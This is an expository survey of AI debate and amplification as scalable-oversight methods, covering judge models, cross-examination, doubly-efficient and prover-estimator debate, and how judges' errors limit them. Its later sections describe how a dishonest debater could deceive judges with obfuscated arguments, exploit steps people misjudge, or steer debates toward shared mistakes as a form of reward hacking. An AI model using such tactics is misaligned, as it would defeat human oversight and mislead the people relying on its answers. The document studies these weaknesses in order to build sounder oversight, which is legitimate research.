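In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, judges of different sizes learned from the same labelled pairs, and each then trained a writer with 4 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter judge rated the writers' stories on an Elo scale. Among judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning, the one with 4 billion parameters produced a writer rated 1467, the one with 8 billion 1513, and the one with 14 billion 1630, where each rating is the average of the writer's five best points in training. On the usual Elo scale, the writer trained by the 14-billion-parameter judge would win about 72 percent of comparisons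 with the writer trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge.

Larger judges thus learned more from the same labels, even when they were more than three times the size of the writer. Raychev and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that judging is harder than writing. Their judges had no critic to narrow what they had to check, so a debate might work with a less capable judge. But developers who want to collect as few human verdicts as possible have good reason to use a strong judge model, even if a weak one could follow the debate.

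### Language models that judge from instructions

If a language model already has most of the knowledge needed to judge a new task, developers may not have to collect any verdicts for that task. They can write instructions for judging, give the model the transcript and use its decision as the reward. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces this approach to Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 used a language model to produce preference labels from a list of written principles. Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on AI feedback gave results comparable to training on human feedback.

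A trained judge model still relies on human judgment, but people supply it earlier. The model learned what counts as a good argument from human-written text and often from human preferences, and people also write its instructions. *ConsistRM* (2026) notes that language models built as reward models generally still depend on high-quality labels or examples of reasoning. The judge's reliability depends on its earlier training, on whether the instructions express what people want, and on whether it applies them correctly to arguments unlike those it has seen.

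The judge model's instructions may be the hardest part to get right. An instruction such as "Choose the debater who said the most useful true thing" leaves open how to weigh a small error against a serious omission. People who judge real debates settle such questions case by case, and a model trained on their verdicts can learn distinctions that nobody thought to write down.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work which found that strong language models agree with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, but favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers. A judge's preference for its own answers would do little harm in self-play, since both debaters are copies of the same model, but the other two biases could decide a debate. To counter position bias, Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and discarded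 pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a small judge with 4 billion parameters did poorly with instructions alone, choosing the same story as the 32-billion-parameter judge 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After training on labelled pairs, it agreed 83 percent of the time. Larger models may need less help, and literary taste is probably harder to put into instructions than the rules for checking a calculation. Agreement on a fixed set of examples is also an imperfect guide, since they found that the judge with the highest agreement did not always train the best writer.

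DeepSeek-V4 takes the idea furthest, because the model under training acts as its own judge. Its judging can then improve along with its other abilities. But the judge is no longer a weaker model trained to imitate people, and it may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

### Amplification also replaces human steps with models

Like debate, amplification can use models in place of people. In this method, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answer and learns to handle harder questions.

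Irving and colleagues divide the work of amplification among three models. The Answerer answers questions, the Questioner learns to produce the smaller questions a person would ask, and the Checker learns to combine the answers as a person would. Amplification therefore trains one powerful model and two models that imitate people, while debate trains two powerful debaters and needs only one model to imitate the human judge.

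In a debate about which of 1,000 vacation destinations is best, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two. Amplification could instead split the list in half, find the best destination in each half the same way, and compare the two winners. The best destination would then have to win about ten comparisons. If each comparison is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it wins all ten only about 90 percent of the time. In the debate, a judge model with the same accuracy makes only one comparison, but the debate finds the best destination only if the debaters are good enough to name it.

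Amplification may get more information from each human contribution, because a person who writes out smaller questions shows the model how to approach the problem, while a debate judge only picks the winner. But writing those questions can take longer than judging, and people may not think of the ones that would expose a subtle error. Irving and colleagues suggest training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers instead of training it to imitate people, which would make it much like a debater. They also suggest that debaters could train on statements written by people, so that people would supply examples of good arguments as well as verdicts.

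## The view that a good protocol needs only a few human checks per question

A judge model saves human time by replacing people in most debates. Theoretical work on debate instead aims to reduce what a person has to check in each debate. In the best case, the debaters carry out a very long computation and the judge checks only one step of it.

### Counting primes by halving the range

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with prime numbers. Counting the primes in a large range is slow, but checking whether one number is prime is easy. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are from 1 to 64, and she says 19 when the right answer is 18. She must then say how many primes each half of the range contains, and her two figures must add up to 19. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the figures must be wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue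 until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six additions and tested one number, while someone counting alone would have had to test all 64. If Alice had said 18, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no false half to name.

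Doubling the range gives the judge only one more addition to check. For numbers up to 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion, the judge checks 40 additions and tests one number. The debaters' work grows much faster. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers up to 2ⁿ. That is about a million steps when n is 40, but about 10³⁰ when n is 200, far more than any real debater could manage.

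Irving and colleagues turn the example into a general theorem. They assume the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the class of questions called P. If one AI system proposes a solution, the judge can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Debate adds replies to the solution, replies to those replies, and so on. With perfect players and a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

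### Cross-examination

Halving works only if Alice's claims keep the same meaning throughout the debate. In *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how dishonest debaters avoided refutation by changing what they meant. In one example, a debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. It defends this by claiming 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4, and then 2 primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the last claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the claim is false. The debater can choose whichever meaning answers the current objection.

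Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose its answer to avoid the attack. Whichever meaning of "between" it gives, the opponent knows which part of the argument to challenge. If several copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Copying a language model this way only requires running it again without the later messages. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

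In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Barnes and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a computation whose memory is too large for the judge to read. Alice can only vaguely describe the state of the memory halfway through the computation. Her description may fit a huge number of different states, so Bob can't tell which half contains the error. With cross-examination, he can ask copies of Alice about individual bits of that state, and they have to answer as if she had written down the whole state at the start.

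Later theoretical work mostly uses the simpler form from the earlier 1,024-step example, in which Alice writes down the whole computation before Bob picks a step. The written record commits Alice to her answers much as questioning her copies would. This form also requires less reading than halving. For a computation with a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, halving requires the judge to read about 20 snapshots of the memory, or 200,000 bits. In cross-examination, the judge reads only a 20-bit step number and the few bits that step depends on.

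Barnes and colleagues worry that training with copies could be unstable. Each debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent is also a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that some player would always gain by changing strategy. Writing out every step avoids the need for copies to coordinate, but it makes the transcript very long.

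### Human judgment as a noisy black box

A program could judge the debate about primes, but not a debate in which the disputed step is whether a contract clause is fair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, therefore represents human judgment as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no. Nobody can see how the oracle works, so the only way to get its answer is to query it. The answers can also be noisy. If three-quarters of people would say yes to a question, each query has an independent 75 percent chance of returning yes. The task is a set of instructions with T steps, some of which call for a human answer.

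The oracle helps explain why the protocol needs a second debater. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if each of its 1,000 clauses is acceptable, and one is not. A judge who reads ten clauses at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the bad one. If Bob, the second debater, points to it, the judge needs to read only that clause.

Random checks work much better when a few errors can't change the result. If a result would be wrong only when more than 10 percent of the human answers behind it were wrong, checking 30 of those answers at random would expose a false result about 96 percent of the time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use this idea to design protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. If a result can tolerate errors in a fraction ε of the answers, one of their protocols needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε. They want to avoid relying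 on two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful, because they think that may be unrealistic.

When people always give the same answer to the same question, cross-examination needs at most one human judgment, however long the task is. An honest debater has to carry out the instructions once, which takes computing time proportional to T log T for a task of T steps. Noisy answers are harder to handle because small errors in Alice's predictions can add up over many steps.

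1. At each step, Alice states the probability p that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the numbers and drops any whole part, so neither debater can control the result.
3. If the result is at most p, the task continues as if a person had said yes. Otherwise, it continues as if a person had said no.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that p is wrong. People then answer that question many times, and Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to p.
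5. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides who wins.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and says that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters consider that study, and the judge compares their answers with Alice's 75 percent. The raters don't have to read the rest of the review.

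The number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the final result is to the individual answers. The theorem applies when changing the chance of a yes on each question by at most δ changes the chance that the whole task ends in yes by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The protocol then needs a number of human judgments proportional to K², regardless of T. If the instructions lead to the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, the honest debater wins at least 60 percent of debates. Repeating the debate 65 times and taking the majority verdict would raise that to about 95 percent but also multiply the human work by 65.

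K is about 1 for a task with a single question, but it can be as large as roughly T when small changes in every answer add up over the whole task. In that case, the protocol would need more judgments than doing the task directly. The protocol saves human work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

### How large the constant is

A number that does not grow with T can still be enormous. The published protocol asks people to answer the disputed question r times, where

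r = 192 × d² × ln 100

and d is 150K, rounded up. When K is 1, r is about 19.9 million. The number is so large because Alice loses if her estimate differs from the measured share by 1/600 or more, which is less than a fifth of a percentage point. Carrying out the task once with real people takes at most T answers. With these settings, the debate therefore saves human work only on tasks that would otherwise call for more than about 20 million judgments.

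The settings are conservative, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter bound on sampling error than the one in the proof, would reduce r to about 3.3 million without changing anything else. Setting d to 10K as well would reduce r to about 15,000, but the honest debater's guaranteed chance of winning would fall to about 51 percent.

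A practical version would probably use a few dozen raters and give up the guarantee. With 20 raters and a true share of 75 percent, the measured share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch Alice if she claims the share is 20 percent, but not if she claims it is 65 percent.

The protocol's other main advance is to reduce the computation an honest debater needs. In Irving and colleagues' theorem, an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to win. In doubly-efficient debate, it needs a number of steps proportional to K²T log T, and it still has the advantage over a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. This result formalizes the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

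The honest debater can work with so little human input because it predicts how people would answer instead of asking them. If its predictions are poor, an honest Alice may state the wrong probabilities and an honest Bob may miss her errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that AI systems may not be able to predict the answer to every question accurately. The theorem also covers only work that people could check themselves given enough time. Alice may propose her own plan, but she must support it with an argument that people could check in this way.

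### Counting the bits the judge reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work differently in *Debate is efficient with your time*. For a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input, they define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to guarantee that an honest debater can win. The judge can read bits from the input or the transcript, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones. The transcript can be any length, since only the bits the judge reads count.

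Their main tool is the circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others by a simple rule, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". They prove that if a circuit can answer the question, its debate query complexity is at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3

The proof uses cross-examination. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit's output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate, and Bob may name one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice is right, she can write down the true values and Bob will find no error. If the output should be 1, following the rule at every gate would give 1 at the last gate. Alice must therefore either write 1 there, which contradicts her claim, or make a mistake at some gate, and in either case Bob can name the gate that defeats her. The judge reads log₂(number of gates) bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for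 its value and inputs.

They also give a protocol that resembles halving. The debaters start at the last gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one more at the end, so the protocol needs few bits when the circuit has few levels. For a circuit with a million gates and 1,000 levels, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 in cross-examination.

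Cross-examination can also shorten the judge's own reasoning. Suppose the judge in another debate would read the whole transcript and then decide using a procedure that a circuit with m gates could carry out. Alice can write down every gate, Bob can name one, and the judge then reads only log₂ m + 3 bits. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a debate, with m growing polynomially in the input length n, so log₂ m grows only in proportion to log n.

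The reverse is also true. A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ places in the transcript, counting every path the reading might take, so the debaters can leave out the rest. If ℓ is a × log₂ n for some constant a, then 2^ℓ is nᵃ, which is polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with added advice that may depend on the input's length but not its content.

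Shortening the judge's reasoning in this way requires a written description of how the judge decides. Nobody has one for a person, and a large language model is almost as hard to describe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for judges whose reasoning the debaters can't inspect.

They also prove a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. If the answer can depend on any of the question's n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, since a debater could safely lie about a bit the judge could never read. Being able to reach n bits requires reading at least about log₂ n bits, or 20 for an input of a million bits.

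Letting the judge pick which bits to read at random hardly helps. A judge who is wrong at most a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pair up inputs that differ in a single bit but have opposite answers, and construct one transcript that fits both. A judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach fewer than an eighth of the input positions. If the differing bit is anywhere else, the judge can't tell the two inputs apart and must be wrong about one of them, so at least 7/16 of the verdicts are wrong.

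### The claim of about 20 queries

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that verifying a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This overstates the result, because 20 is the lower limit for questions that depend on every bit of the input, and the upper limit depends on the size of the circuit.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits to identify the gate | Bits to check it | Total |
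|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 10⁹ | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| 10¹² | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| 10¹⁸ | 60 | 3 | 63 |

Most possible questions need far more than a few human checks. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible yes-or-no questions about n bits, and judges who read only a few bits can decide only a tiny fraction of them. For most questions about a million bits, the judge must read nearly the whole input. But these questions have no reasonably small circuit, and hardly any of them could arise in practice.

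Some practical questions with large circuits might need only about 20 bits, and it would be very hard to prove otherwise. A proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that the problem requires at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for a specific problem in NP is about 5n gates.

The difference between 23 and 63 bits hardly matters for human feedback bandwidth, because in every row of the table the judge checks one gate. All but three of the bits only identify which gate to check, and a computer could find it.

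The number of bits a human provides is a poor measure of the time they spend. Checking a logic gate takes seconds, but making a legal judgment about a contract clause may take an hour, even though each answer is one bit.

### What the debaters must find

If Alice and Bob can both run a circuit with a trillion gates, Bob can find an error in Alice's results by comparing them with his own. Arguments that branch repeatedly are harder to check. If every claim rests on 99 others, and each of those rests on 99 more, there are about 9.5 billion claims five levels down. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that doubly-efficient debate would still query human judgment only once, but that the debaters' computing time would grow with the whole tree. They call this infeasible in most cases.

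Li and colleagues reduce the debaters' work by ruling out arguments that a few errors could overturn. Suppose Alice argues that a majority of 99 published papers support a conclusion because 66 of them do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding an error, even if he doesn't know which ones she got wrong. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on a similar restriction to deal with arguments whose errors neither debater can locate.

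This shortcut requires more human checks. With a one in four chance at each of five levels, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom in one debate out of 4⁵, or 1,024. Catching the error with 95 percent probability would take about 3,070 debates, each ending in a human check. Li and colleagues prove that the number of human answers needed must grow in this way if asking people is the only way to learn about their judgment. This limit applies to the total number of answers used by Bob and the judge. If Bob could predict human answers well enough to search all 9.5 billion claims, the judge would still need only one human answer. The debaters can therefore use less computing time and more human time, or the reverse.

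Some tasks need more than a few human checks. If every clause of a contract must be right, one bad clause changes the result. In a contract with 1,000 clauses, checking one at random would find a single bad clause only one time in 1,000, so the human judge has to read them all.

### Checking one step on its own

The judge needs three bits and a rule to check a logic gate, but a step in an ordinary argument may not make sense by itself. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. One debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases. This is true if "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, but false if it means the ice and the air together. A judge who sees only that sentence can't tell whether it is correct.

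The debaters can add the missing context, but then the judge has more to read. In doubly-efficient debate, the question for the human judge must include everything that could affect the answer. If a contract clause depends on 50 pages of definitions, the judge may have to read them all to check one step.

The bound on bits also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Occasional random mistakes would do limited damage because the judge rules on only one step, but Bob chooses that step. If people consistently misjudge one step in a million, a computation with a trillion steps contains about a million places where a dishonest Bob could make a false objection and win. The noisy oracle doesn't solve this problem, because it treats how often people say yes as the standard for checking Alice's estimate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when people answer some questions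 wrongly.

Experiments have not yet shown how far the theory applies to language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes its protocol from doubly-efficient debate, so its results don't test these theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as their theory predicts.

### One check per debate, many debates per training run

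*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* equates the human effort needed for training with the number of human judgments the judge requests. That number covers only one debate, and a training run includes many.

Under the theorems, each debate can require very little human time. Suppose the 500,000 debates in the earlier example are about contracts with 1,000 clauses, and a person takes a minute to check each clause. Checking every clause would take about 8.3 million hours, while checking one clause per contract would take about 8,300. This is a thousandfold reduction, and it would be larger for longer contracts.

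The theorems describe what honest debaters can achieve once they know how to play, not how much practice it takes to learn, so they don't reduce the number of debates. A simple protocol might make learning easier, since Bob only has to name a step and the verdict depends only on that step, but the theorems don't show this.

The protocol for noisy answers calls on people only when Bob objects, so it would save more time if he rarely objected. If he objected in 5 percent of 500,000 debates, and each objection took one minute of human time, the total would be about 417 hours. But Bob risks nothing by objecting when he is about to lose, so training would teach him to object whenever Alice was ahead. Developers could penalise failed objections, but the theorem doesn't cover a game with that penalty.

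After training, the debate can run without human judgments if the developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. During training, a judge model could check most of the disputed steps, and learning to check single steps may be easier than learning to judge whole debates. But Bob would then gain by finding steps that the model misjudges, and in a long computation he would have many steps to choose from.

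## The view that wrong judgments are a worse problem than scarce ones

If a debater can find the steps that people misjudge, more human time won't stop it from winning. On this view, developers should worry more about which judgments are wrong than about how many they can collect.

The wrong debater can win a human-judged debate in two ways. People may answer the question they are asked incorrectly, or they may answer it correctly when the debate has led to the wrong question because neither debater could find the error that mattered.

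### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose five people judge the same debate, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If all five make the same mistakes, they amount to one judge, and the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time.

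Real judges probably fall in between. Suppose everyone misjudges the same 20 percent of debates, and on the rest each judge errs independently one time in eight. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of 5 is right | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| Majority of 21 is right | 97% | 80% | 70% |
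| Two judges agree with each other | 58% | 82.5% | 100% |

With partly shared errors, no number of judges can raise the majority's accuracy above 80 percent. As the last row shows, the judges in this example agree most often in the case where voting improves accuracy least. Developers might not notice the problem, because they could take that agreement as a sign of reliability.

Shared errors do more damage in training than in voting. If a judge errs at random 30 percent of the time, an honest debater still wins 70 percent of its debates against a dishonest one, and more verdicts make that advantage easier to learn. In debates that every judge gets wrong, the dishonest debater always wins, so training on more verdicts reinforces lying in those debates. The debater can also learn to steer other debates toward the same mistake, which is a form of reward hacking. The share of misjudged debates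 would then rise above the 20 percent that developers measured before training.

### Beliefs and concepts that judges share

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. If one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, her opponent Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

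The first remedy Irving and colleagues list is a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, which helps only if the judges have different beliefs. Developers could also give more weight to people who resist belief bias, since psychologists have partly predicted the bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Training or better instructions might help as well. The studies Irving and colleagues cite disagree about whether time pressure affects belief bias. If it makes the bias worse, hurrying judges to collect more verdicts would add errors that the judges share.

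Judges may also lack the concepts that an argument depends on. This may do no harm if the judge can follow the argument's form without understanding its content. In the dispute about forgetful functors, suppose both debaters accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never met any of these terms can see that she is wrong. But people often reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to formal rules, such as whether an experiment is well designed, and a judge who doesn't understand those concepts can't rely on the argument's form.

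The judge may even lack a whole method of reasoning. Someone who doesn't understand probability may be unable to combine several pieces of weak evidence correctly, and a debater would first have to convince them that the method is sound. Irving and colleagues think an honest admission of ignorance would be acceptable in such cases, but successful lies could be disastrous.

### A machine that consults people

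Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes errors that a better procedure can correct from those it can't. He models the full procedure for answering a question as a machine M that can ask a noisy human oracle H smaller questions, as in doubly-efficient debate. The design of M covers choices such as when to consult people, whether to include counterarguments, and how to train the judges.

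Running M in full would take too many human answers, so debate skips most of M's steps. Even if debate worked perfectly, it would only reproduce M's conclusion. Debate therefore depends on M giving safe answers when its oracle is real, fallible people.

M can correct random errors by asking the same question several times, but it has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error. If people consistently underestimate the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday, asking a thousand of them would not help. But M could ask how many pairs there are in the group (253) and how likely any one pair is to match (1 in 365), then calculate that the chance is about 50 percent.

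Neither method works if people are wrong about everything M could ask them about a subject. Their answers are M's only evidence, so it would reach the same conclusion as if those answers were true.

Since few machines would be robust enough in practice, Irving proposes a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions under some distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones. He then adds a debate rule that lets Bob choose a set of questions making up at most ε of μ and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when her argument was robust to errors in that fraction of answers.

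Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on five answers, he can replace them all, even if people answered all five correctly. If her case uses 1,000 answers and any 800 would be enough, he can't defeat it.

The writer Wei Dai objected that the answers relevant to one narrow question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, in which case Bob could replace all of them. He also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

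The choice of μ is just as important. People may be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could end most of their debates on the questions people get wrong. Developers can watch debates to find out which questions the debaters ask, but they would still be assuming that people answer those questions well.

Bob's set of questions would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests having a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, decide whether to reject the human answer to each question, much as cross-examination uses copies of a debater. Sampling questions from μ would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance what to reject throughout the debate, which could be very hard, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

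### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

The wrong debater can also win when people answer every question correctly. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates about physics with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

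One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but its factors are so hard to find that an encryption system relies on that difficulty for its security. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number.

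Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that such an argument is suspicious. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could see, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

They also give a general method in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. She can then split each claim in a similar way with a new statement, and exactly one of the resulting claims will be false. After 20 rounds of splitting there are about a million claims, any of which could be the false one.

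This defeats any protocol that saves human time by having Bob lead the judge to one error. In the debate about counting primes, Bob could name the false half at every step because he knew the true counts. Here he can only guess, and if he guesses at each of 20 steps, he will reach the false claim about once in a million debates. In the other debates, the judge checks a true claim, finds it true and gives Alice the win.

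An honest argument can also have a million steps that all need to be right. A dishonest Bob can then claim that it contains a mistake he can't find. The judge again sees a long argument, a debater who doubts it, and a step that turns out to be correct. If half of these arguments are honest and half contain one false step in a million, a perfectly accurate check of one random step gives the judge about half a millionth of a bit of information about whether the argument is honest. Dishonest debaters can win by obfuscation if the judge trusts every argument that survives a check, but honest debaters can't use long arguments if the judge distrusts them all.

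Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, but only for arguments short enough for Alice to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges should trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose it when its conclusion was wrong. Such an argument must be either small or robust, meaning that only many errors could overturn it. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified this way. An expert is often right to be 90 percent confident because of long experience, but can't turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

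### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. The paper's main theorem originally relied on a faulty definition, which Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

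1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
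4. The protocol draws a random set of answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the main claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from the second step with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice gains or loses according to how Bob's probability compares with that answer.

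Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick one and would miss the error nine times out of ten. Now he can say that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which fits his view that the main claim is false. Alice chooses a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low. If a person then checks it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain from obfuscation is zero because she doesn't know where the error is either.

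### When the guarantee applies

Giving Bob this option makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can still assign each a 90 percent probability and insist that the main claim is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim.

The protocol therefore needs arguments that small errors can't overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10, because an error of 10 percent in each can overturn it completely. In the earlier example of 66 supporting papers out of 99, Bob has to flip about a quarter of the 66 to overturn the majority. This means he must cast at least 25 percent doubt on some of them, so ρ is about 4.

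Stability lets Alice catch Bob when he spreads his error across many subclaims. With ρ = 4, if Bob is completely wrong about the main claim but keeps his numbers consistent, he must be off by at least 25 percent on some subclaim. Alice chooses the one with the largest error. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so Bob loses just as much for an error a quarter of the size. Spreading the error therefore delays his loss without reducing it, and in the last round a person's answer exposes whatever error remains.

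The theorem has a part for each player, where d is the depth of the argument:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average earnings to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an amount that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

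An Alice who answers 80 percent of questions correctly can therefore earn only about 80 percent of what an honest one can. This limit on a dishonest Alice holds even when arguments are unstable, so an unstable argument may prevent the system from giving a true answer but doesn't let Alice gain by lying. If training lets Bob adapt to each change in Alice's strategy, and nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can follow, she does best by answering almost all of them correctly.

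### How many human judgments it needs

Each debate needs only one human answer, in the last round, and Bob's probabilities replace human judgment everywhere else. But one debate gives little information about whether Alice is honest, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. In the older protocol, where each level has q subclaims and Bob has to guess, that number grows in proportion to q^d.

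With ten subclaims at each of five levels, the older protocol would need on the order of 100,000 debates before Bob found an error. With ρ = 4, the new one would need about 1,000. If each human answer takes ten minutes, the human work falls from about 16,700 hours to about 170, ignoring constant factors. If every step of the argument must be right, ρ equals 10 and the advantage disappears. These estimates include only the work needed to get the first useful signal, not a full training run.

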